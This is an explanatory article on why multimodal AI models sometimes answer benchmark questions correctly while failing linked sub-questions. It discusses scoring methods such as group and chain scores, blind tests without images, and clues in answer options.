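# Correct answers with failed sub-skills in multimodal AI benchmarks

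## What the pattern is and how it is counted

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers questions about them. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually publish a single score for each model, the share of questions it got right. Many benchmark questions are composite, meaning that a person would answer them in steps. To count the blocks in a stack, for example, a person typically counts the visible blocks and then works out how many more must be underneath to support them. A model can give the right total but the wrong number of visible blocks for the same picture. Researchers have found mismatches of this kind in questions about photographs, visual puzzles and block counting, and they disagree about how much weight to give a correct answer in such cases.

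Suppose a picture shows a structure of eleven blocks, nine visible and two hidden. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) asks models questions about such pictures one at a time, so that no answer can depend on an earlier one. One question is "How many TOTAL objects are present in the object structure?" Another asks for the number of visible objects. An object counts as visible if any part of a face shows, and a hidden object exists only where something visible has to rest on it, so each question has a single right answer. A model that answers 11 for the total and 8 for the visible blocks gets the visible count wrong, but its correct total still raises its accuracy on totals.

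The question about the total is the target task, the composite question on which the benchmark reports accuracy. The question about visible blocks is a sub-task (or sub-question), a simpler question about the same picture that tests one skill the target seems to need. A sub-task is a prerequisite if the benchmark's designers think a model must solve it before solving the target or a later sub-task.

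It is hard to prove that something is a prerequisite. For *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write sub-questions for questions about photographs that require some reasoning. They tested whether the sub-questions were sufficient to answer the main question, but not whether they were necessary, because a checker would have to think of every possible way to reach the answer. Workers who saw the sub-questions and their answers, but not the photograph, got 89.3% of the main questions right by majority vote, compared with 52% when neither the photograph nor the sub-questions were shown.

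An unsupported correct answer is a correct target answer on an item where the model got at least one linked sub-task wrong. Unlike "shortcut", the term doesn't imply a cause. A shortcut is a route to the right answer that bypasses the ability the question's designers meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Calling the model's 11 a shortcut therefore means guessing both how the model got there and how it will do on the next picture, since the two replies establish neither.

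Labels that name a cause can mislead. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. They labelled correct answers "genuine" if the boxes were right and "right without seeing" if the boxes were wrong. On V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large images, InternVL3.5-8B answered about 53% correctly, and almost all of those answers were labelled "right without seeing". The model could hardly draw correct boxes at all, but it scored only 35% without the images, so it was getting something from them on a fair number of the questions where its boxes were wrong.

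### Four outcomes for each item

An item with one target task and one sub-task has four possible outcomes, because the answer to each can be right or wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate them with the question "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" and the sub-question of whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. They tested Pythia, a leading 2018 system, on many such pairs.

| Main question | Sub-question | Share of Pythia's question pairs |
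|---|---|---|
| right | right | 50.05% |
| right | wrong | 19.73% |
| wrong | right | 17.40% |
| wrong | wrong | 12.83% |

When a model correctly answers both that the banana is ripe and that it is yellow, its answers are consistent with good reasoning, though it may not have used the color to judge ripeness. When both answers are wrong, poor perception could explain the wrong main answer, so we can't judge the model's reasoning.

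The row with a right main answer and a wrong sub-answer matters most for the dispute. Selvaraju and colleagues thought a shortcut or luck was the more likely cause, but they also allowed for more innocent explanations. The model might have based its answer about ripeness on black spots on the skin, which no sub-question mentioned. It might also have detected the colour but failed to connect it with the word "yellow", or misinterpreted the sub-question.

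How often the pattern occurs depends on how strictly one counts. The crowdworkers supplied about three sub-questions per main question. Among pairs with a correct main answer, Pythia got the sub-question wrong in 28% of cases, but it missed every linked sub-question only about 9% of the time. The loosest criterion counts a correct answer as unsupported if at least one linked sub-question is answered wrong, so linking more sub-questions to each main question will by itself tend to raise the count.

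When a model gets the sub-tasks right but the target wrong, the failure is a different one, because the model has not combined the steps correctly. Research on text-only models measures this with the "compositionality gap", a term from Press and colleagues (2022). *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of examples where a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. For example, a model might correctly name the country a park is in and that country's capital, but answer wrongly when asked for the capital of the country where the park is.

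The same failure occurs with images. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) separates a perceptual failure, where the model never extracted the relevant evidence, from a process failure, where it extracted the evidence but gave an answer that does not follow from it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) similarly separates recognising facts from integrating them. Ding and colleagues found a clear case in pictures of familiar things with an altered count, such as an animal with an extra leg. On 26.5% of those questions, Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes and then answered with the wrong number.

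Composition failures lower the target score and so show up as errors in ordinary accuracy, whereas unsupported correct answers raise the score. The four outcomes need separate counts because a single count of disagreements between target and sub-task would mix these two cases.

### Three rates from one table

Researchers boil the four counts down to rates, and the choice of rate changes the result.

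| Rate | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Relation integrity | P(sub-task right \| target right) | how often a correct target answer comes with a correct sub-answer |
| Its converse | P(target right \| sub-task right) | how often the model gets from a correct sub-answer to a correct target answer |
| Lift | P(target right \| sub-task right) − P(target right \| sub-task wrong) | how much better the model does on the target when its sub-answer is right |

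Rim and colleagues use the name "relation integrity" for the quantity that Selvaraju and colleagues had called "consistency". An easy scene can produce lift by itself because it makes both questions easy, so Rim and colleagues also compute a stricter form of lift that compares different respondents on the same scene.

An invented example shows how much the rates can differ. Models A and B each answer 1,000 items, and both score 60% on the target and 70% on the sub-task.

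| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 420 |
| Only the target right | 60 | 180 |
| Only the sub-task right | 160 | 280 |
| Neither right | 240 | 120 |
| Relation integrity | 540/600 = 90% | 420/600 = 70% |
| Converse | 540/700 = 77% | 420/700 = 60% |
| Target accuracy when the sub-task is wrong | 60/300 = 20% | 180/300 = 60% |
| Lift | 57 points | 0 points |

Model B has three times as many unsupported correct answers as model A. If counting the visible blocks and getting the total were unrelated skills, B would be expected to get both right on 42% of items (60% of 70%), which matches its actual result of 420 out of 1,000. B is equally likely to get the total right whether or not it counts the visible blocks correctly.

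The average target and sub-task scores don't show how often a model gets both answers right on the same item. With both averages fixed, the number of such items could be anywhere from 300 to 600, and integrity anywhere from 50% to 100%. Measuring integrity therefore requires matching the answers item by item. Rim and colleagues criticize SpaCE-10, an earlier benchmark, for reporting its simple and composite questions separately.

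As Model B shows, integrity equals sub-task accuracy when the skills are unrelated. An integrity of 95% is therefore unimpressive if the model gets 95% of all the sub-questions right. Pythia's integrity was 72% and its overall accuracy on the sub-questions was 67%, so the two kinds of answer were only slightly related. The lift is about 14 points. The headline figure of 28% inconsistent answers should likewise be compared with the roughly 33% that unrelated skills with Pythia's accuracies would have produced.

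Newer models show sharper contrasts. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) gave five models 209 picture puzzles and had each model describe the puzzle in words before answering it in the same response. GPT-5.2 then judged each description against a human-verified reference. The description serves as the sub-task. The paper reports the converse rates, but combining them with the overall scores gives all four counts, from which the other two rates can be calculated.

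| Model | Both right | Only the answer right | Only the description right | Neither | Integrity | Converse | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 | 43 | 12 | 141 | 23% | 52% | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 | 18 | 40 | 61 | 83% | 69% | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 99% | 91% | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 | 27 | 16 | 3 | 86% | 91% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 | 28 | 21 | 4 | 85% | 88% | 1 |

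GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 have the same converse, since each solved 91% of the puzzles it described correctly. They differ greatly in lift, because GPT-4o almost never solved a puzzle it had described wrongly, while Claude Opus 5 solved 27 of the 30 it had described wrongly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Opus 5 have nearly equal integrity but very different lift. LLaVA has by far the lowest integrity, mostly because only 25 of its 209 descriptions passed, but its odds of a correct answer were much better when its description was correct.

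These results are weak evidence that the two newest models solve puzzles without seeing them properly. The lift was calculated from 16 failed descriptions for GPT-4o and 30 for Claude Opus 5. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also warn that a "failed" label is unreliable, because the description may have been adequate, and that a model can leave a detail out of its description and still use it to solve the puzzle. A lift near zero is equally consistent with a model that does not need the sub-skill and a sub-task that does not measure it.

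### What people infer from a score

The difference between A and B matters because people read a benchmark score as evidence of an ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that it is crucial for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a University of Oxford thesis, observes that researchers often report results as if they were the ability itself, for example by treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as a general ability in mathematics. The thesis fits a statistical model that separates scores from underlying abilities. Its estimates of ability predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than estimates from scaling laws, which are based on model size.

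The predictions for A and B differ on new data. A model's target accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on items where it gets the sub-task right and its accuracy on items where it gets the sub-task wrong. Suppose a new set of pictures has worse lighting, and both models now get the visible count right only 40% of the time instead of 70%. If the conditional rates in the table carried over, A's target accuracy would drop from 60% to about 43%, and B's would stay at 60%.

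So the model with the better integrity might well do worse on the new pictures, but a developer could have predicted its drop. B's 60% holds only if whatever B relies on is still there in the new pictures, and the table doesn't show what that is. It might be a sound method that nobody thought to test, such as multiplying out a full box and subtracting the gaps, or it might be a habit of guessing common totals. Selvaraju and colleagues expected the worse case, writing that a model with inconsistent answers would fail to generalise to the same question about another image, but they offered this as a reason for concern and did not test it.

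Counting how often the pattern occurs does not explain it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that earlier consistency checks show that related answers disagree, but not which answer is at fault or why. There are four competing views on these questions.

- The first is that unsupported correct answers are probably shortcuts and should earn no credit, or less of it, for instance through a group score that marks linked questions together.
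- The second view puts the blame on the test, whose questions can often be answered from their wording or answer options without the image.
- According to the third, a final answer conceals the route to it, so examiners should also mark the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.
- On the fourth view the sub-question is the weak link, and a wrong reply to it may not mean that the skill is missing.

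The views differ on four questions that experiments can address. How many mismatches would guessing and noise alone produce? Does the target answer depend on the sub-skill at all? What happens to that answer when an experimenter puts a correct or false sub-answer into the prompt? Does a model trained only on final answers also learn the sub-skills?

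## First view: such answers should earn no credit

A person who judges from a photograph that a banana is ripe has normally seen its colour and can name it. People who hold the first view argue that if a model answers "yes" when asked whether the banana is ripe but "green" when asked its colour, it can't have reached its "yes" in the ordinary way. It may have learned in training that "yes" is the usual answer to such questions, or that bananas in photographs are mostly ripe, or it may have been lucky. In any of these cases the model did not judge this banana, so its answer should not count as evidence that it can.

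*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people solve a problem about an image by finding the relevant clues in the picture and then applying what they know, and that someone who skips either step usually gets the answer wrong. If a model fails one of these steps and still answers correctly, it is natural to suspect a guess or a trick. Huang and colleagues call such a correct answer a Type-I error, the statistical term for a false positive, because the model gets credit for an understanding it doesn't have.

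There is also the practical worry that a model that habitually answers "yes" to questions about bananas will get them wrong once the pictures include unripe ones. With four answer options, blind guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, and ordinary accuracy gives those answers full credit.

### How often models contradict themselves

The early evidence comes from questions about photographs. In 2020 Selvaraju and colleagues released VQA-introspect, which attaches about 238,000 perception questions to some 77,000 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from VQA, a large public collection of such questions. Most perception questions follow a few patterns, such as beginning with "How many" or containing the word "color", so the researchers used hand-written rules to filter them out, which left 18% of the collection. Crowdworkers checked the remaining questions, and the researchers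 dropped those on which people disagreed too much about the answer, leaving about 13% of VQA.

A smaller group of 144 workers then wrote the sub-questions. The researchers chose them from 540 people who had passed a first test, after reading their work. For each picture and reasoning question, three workers wrote and answered every perception question they thought necessary for the main answer. Other workers reviewed the results, and a majority of them judged 87.8% of the sub-questions to be about perception alone. On these questions, Pythia missed the sub-question in 28% of the pairs where its main answer was right.

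The researchers checked that the sub-answers are usually enough to settle the main question, but they didn't check that the sub-answers are necessary, and the argument about the banana works only if they are. Some sub-questions are much closer to necessary than others. When the main question was whether a giraffe was at a zoo, the workers sensibly asked whether there was a fence, but they also asked whether the grass was shorter than three inches. A model that sees the fence and misjudges the grass has good grounds for answering "zoo", yet its mistake about the grass still raises its rate of inconsistent answers.

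Selvaraju and colleagues reported the consistency rate beside the ordinary accuracy, without taking any marks away. They treated the mismatch as a fault to repair and used a training method to push the model to attend to the same part of the image for both questions.

Two years later, Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, wrote a program to choose the sub-questions instead of relying on crowdworkers. The program breaks a question about a video into a graph of simpler questions, in which every parent question is a composition of its children. Their benchmark, AGQA-Decomp, contains 2.3 million of these graphs, with an average of 11.49 sub-questions each, and 4.55 million new sub-questions in total. They tested three leading systems of the time on it. One of their measures, "right for the wrong reasons", concerns parent questions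 that a model answers correctly after getting a child question wrong.

This design largely answers the objection about the grass, because the program builds the parent out of its children. It doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a question asks whether a person picked up a cup or a book, and the person picked up only the cup. A model that saw the person pick up the cup, but wrongly believes they took the book as well, still gives the right answer for a good reason. Because the question uses "or", the model can answer it correctly without getting the child about the book right, although both children belong to the question.

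### Making credit depend on the simpler questions

A consistency rate in a second column is easy to ignore, and later benchmarks built the simpler questions into the score itself. ViLMA, a video benchmark (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023), pairs its main tests with simple proficiency tests and reports how often a model passes both. VLind-Bench (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a longer series of checks to measure how far models ignore the picture and answer from what they learned about the world from text. It includes AI-generated pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as one of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword.

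A model that says the statue is holding a torch may be ignoring the picture, but it may also have failed to recognise the statue. And a model that says "sword" may simply not know about the torch. Lee and colleagues therefore ask four things about each item:

- With an ordinary picture of the statue, does the model know that it holds a torch?
- With the altered picture, can the model tell that the statue is there and that an umbrella is not?
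- If a sentence in the prompt says that the statue holds a sword, will the model go along with it?
- With the altered picture and no such sentence, does the model say that the statue holds a sword?

Each check consists of one true and one false statement, and the model has to judge both correctly. The last check is the target, and the score for it is

score = items on which the model passes all four checks ÷ items on which it passes the first three.

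Lee and colleagues exclude items with a failed early check from both the numerator and denominator of this fraction, so these items neither help nor hurt the model. This is milder than marking the answers wrong.

The difference between this score and plain accuracy on the target can be large:

| Model | Target accuracy on all items | Score where the early checks were passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 89.8% |
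| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 20.9% | 42.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 21.0% | 14.6% |

LLaVA and InstructBLIP score equally well on plain accuracy. But InstructBLIP did worse on the items where it had passed the early checks than it did overall, so it must have done better on the items where it had failed one. People who hold the first view would expect that pattern from a model that guesses. LLaVA did better where it had passed the checks, as one would hope. The method's weakness is that it scores each model on a different set of items, because it counts only those where the model passed the early checks. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B failed the first check on every item, so it has no score on the target.

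MMEvalPro is stricter. Huang and colleagues took 2,138 multiple-choice questions from three well-known benchmarks, MMMU (college subjects), ScienceQA (school science), and MathVista (mathematics with figures). Graduate students added two questions to each original, one about what is in the picture and one about the knowledge the problem requires. A model gets credit for a triplet only if it answers all three questions correctly, and its "genuine accuracy" is the share of triplets for which it gets credit. The "consistency gap" is its accuracy on the original questions minus its genuine accuracy, or the share of all triplets in which it got the original question right but missed at least one of the added ones.

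| | Accuracy on the original questions | Genuine accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 61.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o without the images | 53.0% | 8.1% |
| Random guessing | 31.3% | 2.5% |

When the images were removed, GPT-4o's score fell by only 12 points on the original questions, but its genuine accuracy fell by 22 points, to barely a quarter of what it had been. Huang and colleagues see this as support for their measure, since a test of vision should distinguish a model that has the picture from one that doesn't. Some of that difference is built into the measure, because one question in every triplet asks directly what the picture shows.

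Their worked example is mixed evidence for this view. The figure shows a triangle ABC with a 110° angle at A. The lines that bisect the angles at B and C meet at a point O, and the original question asks for the angle BOC. GPT-4o wrote that BOC is 90° plus half of A and correctly answered 145°. It then counted five triangles in the figure, which has two. When asked for the general relation between A and BOC, it chose a wrong formula instead of the one it had just used.

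Miscounting the triangles looks like a failure of perception, but working out the angle doesn't require counting them. The failed knowledge question is odder, because GPT-4o's working for the 145° answer contains the right formula. An examiner might mark it down for contradicting itself, but would find it harder to argue that it reached the answer without the knowledge.

The fuller results raise the same doubt. If GPT-4o got its right answers by seeing the picture properly, it should do better on perception questions when it got the original question right than it does on perception questions in general.

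| Accuracy on the perception questions | MMMU | ScienceQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all items | 63.1% | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o, where the original answer was right | 63.3% | 77.2% | 53.6% |
| Graduate students, all items | 80.7% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Graduate students, where the original answer was right | 93.6% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

A correct original answer barely predicted whether GPT-4o would get the perception question right, and on MathVista its chances were slightly worse after one. Holders of the first view can read this as proof that GPT-4o's answers didn't come from the picture, but the perception questions may often have tested something that the problem didn't need. The students showed a clear link between the two kinds of question only on MMMU. On ScienceQA and MathVista, their perception accuracy was about two points higher after a correct original answer, though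 it had little room to rise further, and few people would conclude that the students were guessing.

Qiao, Tan and colleagues were stricter still in We-Math (2024), a benchmark of visual mathematics problems. They split each multi-step problem into its steps and asked about every step separately. A wrong answer to the whole problem earns half a point if the steps are correct, but a right answer with a failed step earns nothing. They call the latter "rote memorization", although a failed step cannot show that the model had memorized anything. About a third of GPT-4o's correct answers to multi-step problems fell into this category on their strict standard, compared with about 1% on a looser standard that forgives some failed steps.

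### Partial credit in Video-MME-v2

All-or-nothing scoring loses information, because a model that gets two questions of a triplet right earns the same zero as one that gets none. In *Video-MME-v2*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for an intermediate scoring method. Their benchmark, released in April 2026, is the most developed version of the first view so far.

It contains 800 videos that average about ten minutes, each with four linked questions. More than 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, which makes them less likely to be in models' training data. Every question has eight answer options, so a random guess has a one in eight chance of being correct. At least one wrong option matches part of the video but contradicts it in some detail. Twelve annotators and fifty reviewers spent 3,300 hours on the questions, and they removed any that Gemini-3-Pro could answer from the text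 alone.

The four questions about a video form a group, and the scoring depends on the type of group. In a consistency group they test one ability from several sides. For counting, a group might ask for the number of players in a single frame, the kinds of action in a short clip, how often one action occurs across several clips, and the number of segments in the whole video. If a model gets N of the four right, its score for the group is (N/4)²:

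| Right answers out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Squared score | 0% | 6.25% | 25% | 56.25% | 100% |

The first right answer in a group adds about 6 points and the fourth adds about 44, so a lucky guess in an otherwise failed group earns very little, and the largest gain comes from getting the whole group right.

The questions in a coherence group form a chain, in the order in which a person might reason. In one example, a film character fakes his death. The first question asks for the visible signs that he has died, the second for details that don't fit a real death, the third for the purpose of the trick, and the fourth for the conclusion. Fu and colleagues score these groups with "first-error truncation", which counts only the correct answers before the first mistake.

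The paper gives no formula for turning the length of that run into a score. On its website, the Video-MME team describes the truncation as coming "on top of non-linear scoring", which suggests that they square the run just as they square N. But the published scores fit a plain fraction better. Without subtitles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 25.3% of all questions right. If each answer in a chain had that chance of being right, independently of the others, the model's chain score would be about 8.4 with the plain fraction and about 3.5 with the square. The reported score is 8.8. This is only a rough test, because the questions get harder along a chain and the 25.3% covers both types of group.

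Suppose a model answers the questions about the faked death and gets the first, third and fourth right but misses the details that don't fit. Its score depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Score for the chain |
|---|---|
| Only the final conclusion counts | 100% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 75% |
| Squared score, as in a consistency group | 56.25% |
| Run before the first mistake, as a fraction | 25% |
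| Run before the first mistake, squared | 6.25% |
| All four answers must be right | 0% |

The score depends on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are. If the model had missed only the fourth question, it would have had a run of three correct answers and scored 75% or 56.25%, but if it had missed only the first, it would have scored zero. This is reasonable if nobody can reach the later answers without the earlier ones. But a viewer might miss the signs of death, hear another character explain the whole trick ten minutes later, and answer the last question correctly from evidence in the video.

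With these rules the distance between models and people grows:

| | Average accuracy | Group score | Consistency groups | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 90.7 | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1% | 49.4 | 50.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 512 frames | 55.9% | 39.1 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5, 50 frames | 55.6% | 37.0 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

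Gemini-3-Pro, the best model in the test, trails the experts by 29 points on average accuracy and by 41 on the group score. Fu and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy substantially overestimates what models can do. They also divide each model's group score by its average accuracy and treat the ratio, about 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B, as a measure of robustness. But any squared score falls below the average when mistakes are scattered at random, so part of the drop can be explained without shortcuts.

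The group score changes the gaps between models much more than their ranking, so it rarely changes which of two models scores higher. One exception is Gemini-3-Flash, which is slightly ahead of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro on average accuracy (61.1% against 60.5%) but slightly behind on the group score (42.5 against 43.3). A few other close pairs also swap places.

The comparison with people is also uneven. The experts who set the human score came from the review team, which had already worked through the questions to check them. The models saw different amounts of each video. GPT-5 received 50 frames, about one every twelve seconds for a video of average length, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 39.1 with 512 frames but 30.6 with 64. Models may have missed some answers in a group because the relevant moment fell between two frames.

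Fu and colleagues sort the questions into three levels: finding information, following events over time, and complex reasoning. They report that scores fall from each level to the next in all models, and infer that mistakes at the lower levels carry over into the higher ones. This claim is central to the first view. Gemini-3-Pro's scores of 64.0, 50.0 and 40.6 fit the reported pattern. But without the sound it scored 43.2 on the first level and 45.4 on the second, and Qwen3.5-27B, in its reasoning mode with 512 frames, scored higher on the second level than on the first even with subtitles. A steady fall would in any case be weak evidence, since the third-level questions might just be harder. To show that mistakes carry over, Fu and colleagues would have to measure how much getting the lower-level steps right improves the third-level answers.

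### The same rules on aerial video

*RAVEN-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same scoring for videos of vehicles, boats and aircraft, filmed from a plane with an ordinary camera and an infrared one. The targets are often tiny and drop out of sight. The scoring is appealing here because a model can choose the right description of an event after losing track of the vehicle involved, and an analyst who relied on that description would have no warning that this had happened.

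There are 100 pairs of videos, with twelve four-option questions for each pair. Eight of the questions form a consistency group and the other four form a chain. In one chain, about a tug towing a barge, the first question is about the ordinary camera's footage and the second is about the infrared footage. The third requires the model to combine the two, and the fourth is about the whole clip. Hu and colleagues specify how to score a chain, which Fu and colleagues left open. The score is the plain fraction L/K, where L is the number of right answers before the first mistake and K is the length of the chain.

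Across the 26 models tested, the squared consistency score averaged 16.9 points below the ordinary score, and the chain score averaged 21.8 points below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best ordinary score, 49.6, but scored only 36.8 for consistency and 30.2 for chains. People who answered a sample of 120 questions scored 82.3, 77.1 and 69.6 on the same three measures, so their chain score was also almost 13 points below their ordinary score.

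Hu and colleagues also checked whether the squaring was responsible for their findings. For four models, they scored the consistency groups in three ways:

| | UniRS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in the groups | 57.9 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 25.3 |
| Squared score | 37.2 | 36.8 | 33.4 | 8.4 |
| Groups with all eight right | 23.4 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 2.2 |

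The four models rank in the same order in every row, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the squared penalty alone did not produce the contrast between models. That seems right, but it also means that squaring adds no information about the order of these four models beyond what the plain average gives. Squaring does, however, account for the size of the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to fall from 49.6 on the whole benchmark to 36.8 when Hu and colleagues score its answers in groups, but its plain average on those same grouped questions was higher than its whole-benchmark score, at 57.2. The same is true of UniRS and Qwen3-VL-235B.

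The figures call for some caution. With 100 consistency groups, the share that a model gets entirely right has to be a whole percentage, but none of the four figures in the last row is one, so they can't be simple counts. The scores for UniRS, a model for satellite and aerial images that Hu and colleagues single out for the strongest grouped scores, have a larger problem. Its results at the three levels of difficulty imply about 573 right answers out of 1,200. About 463 of those belong to the consistency groups, which leaves 110 for the chains. A chain score of 33.4 requires about 134, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

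A different experiment in the same paper comes closer to supporting the first view, because it tested the evidence for each answer rather than a related skill. Hu and colleagues removed the answer options and asked six models to give a short answer and the evidence for it: which camera showed it, when, and how it changed. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written each response, judged the answer and the evidence separately. On average, 34.8% of the answers were right, and 27.1% were right with correct evidence, so roughly one in five right answers lacked correct evidence.

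The chain score rests on a stronger assumption. Hu and colleagues asked the model each question separately, giving it the video and the four options but not the earlier questions or its answers to them. A mistake about the infrared picture in question two therefore can't have misled the model in question four. It only suggests that the model also misread the picture when it worked on question four, and a model's reading of the same picture can change from one question to another.

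Hu and colleagues also ran the questions without the video. The best result was 28.4, against 24.8 for random choice, so the wording alone gave away few answers. On this benchmark, then, models needed the video even when they got the event right and the groundwork wrong.

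## Second view: the test questions give the answer away

Without the video, models did little better than chance on RAVEN-Bench. They do much better on many other benchmarks without the images or video, and the second view is that this explains most unsupported correct answers. Suppose a benchmark asks for the height of the refrigerator in a picture. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 cm tall, so a model that answers 165 cm will usually be close, even without using the picture. General knowledge is much less help if a sub-question asks whether the refrigerator reaches higher than the door beside it, so the model may get that wrong. Its correct answer about the height would then count as unsupported, even though that question didn't require the picture.

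The refrigerator example comes from *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. The pattern can be true of the world, like the height of refrigerators, or an accident of how the designers chose their questions. On this view, a group score penalizes the model for a fault in the test, and the better remedy is to find the faulty questions and remove or rewrite them.

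### Taking the image away

The simplest way to find questions that give the answer away is the blind test. The tester deletes the image or video from the prompt, leaves the question and answer options, and runs the benchmark as usual. If the score stays well above chance, the model must be getting some of the answers from the text or from memory.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four models blind on six benchmarks, three general and three medical. They left the prompts unchanged, including instructions to answer "based on the provided image", and didn't mention that the image was missing. For each model and benchmark they calculated

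mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These percentages look worse than they are because the formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

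Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts don't support this for Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, it got 335 right (32%) without the images and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points. The gain from images was also larger than its accuracy without them on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions.

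The wording of the prompt affects the result too. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Many blind tests include a similar instruction, so they may miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

Refusals also lower the score. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran blind tests on picture quizzes from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image.

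| | GPT-5 with images | GPT-5 without | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA (1,141 questions) | 86.6% | 82.9% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| NEJM (743 questions) | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| NEJM questions that need the image (175) | 66.3% | 37.7% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Random guessing would get 20% on the 175 questions. GPT-4o got 3.4% because it often declined to answer, so a low blind score doesn't necessarily mean the questions are sound.

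The JAMA result is not very surprising, because the questions describe the patient, and clinicians who reviewed the benchmark judged that a reader could answer most of them from the text. They test medical knowledge more than the ability to interpret images, so a model that answers them without the images may be using medical knowledge. The result on the 175 NEJM questions is harder to explain, because the text is often only "What is the diagnosis?" and GPT-5 still got almost twice the chance score without the images.

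### Clues in the answer options

Gu and colleagues traced part of that score to the wrong answer options. The researchers kept the correct answer and replaced the wrong ones, one by one, with irrelevant options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and then 20.0%, which is chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can see the image can easily rule out irrelevant diagnoses.

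The blind model was therefore using the original set of options, and either of two explanations would account for the fall. The model might have seen the question in training, since many of these quizzes are online, and the question is so short that only the options make it recognisable. Or it might have learned a pattern in how question writers choose wrong diagnoses to go with a right one.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested particular clues by editing them out. The researchers collected 7,706 questions from six medical datasets. Open models in 13 configurations averaged 62.6% accuracy with the complete question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The researchers then looked for questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, as it often is in badly written exams. GPT-5.4 rewrote the options to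 remove this difference without changing the correct answer.

On 306 such pairs, accuracy fell by 6.6 points after the edit. It fell by 3.5 points when the edit removed wrong options that were easy to spot because of words like "always" or "never", and by 4.8 points when it removed a place or direction that only the correct option mentioned.

An edit might simply make a question harder, so Wang and colleagues checked which wrong options the models chose when they no longer answered correctly. After the edits for length, the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, so some of their choices had depended on length. But the questions were chosen because they had this flaw, and the models still correctly answered most of the ones they had got right before.

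### Swapping images between questions

A model may behave oddly when the image is missing, because that is an unusual input. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, therefore replaced the image with one from another question in the same benchmark, so that the model saw a normal picture unrelated to the question. They also kept the image and swapped the question, and for a baseline they swapped both.

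They applied this to 23 multiple-choice benchmarks, using the majority vote of three sizes of Cambrian-1. Only four benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V\*) required the image and the question together. With the right question and a random image, the models beat the baseline by 35 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 on GQA (questions about photographs) and 11 on MMMU.
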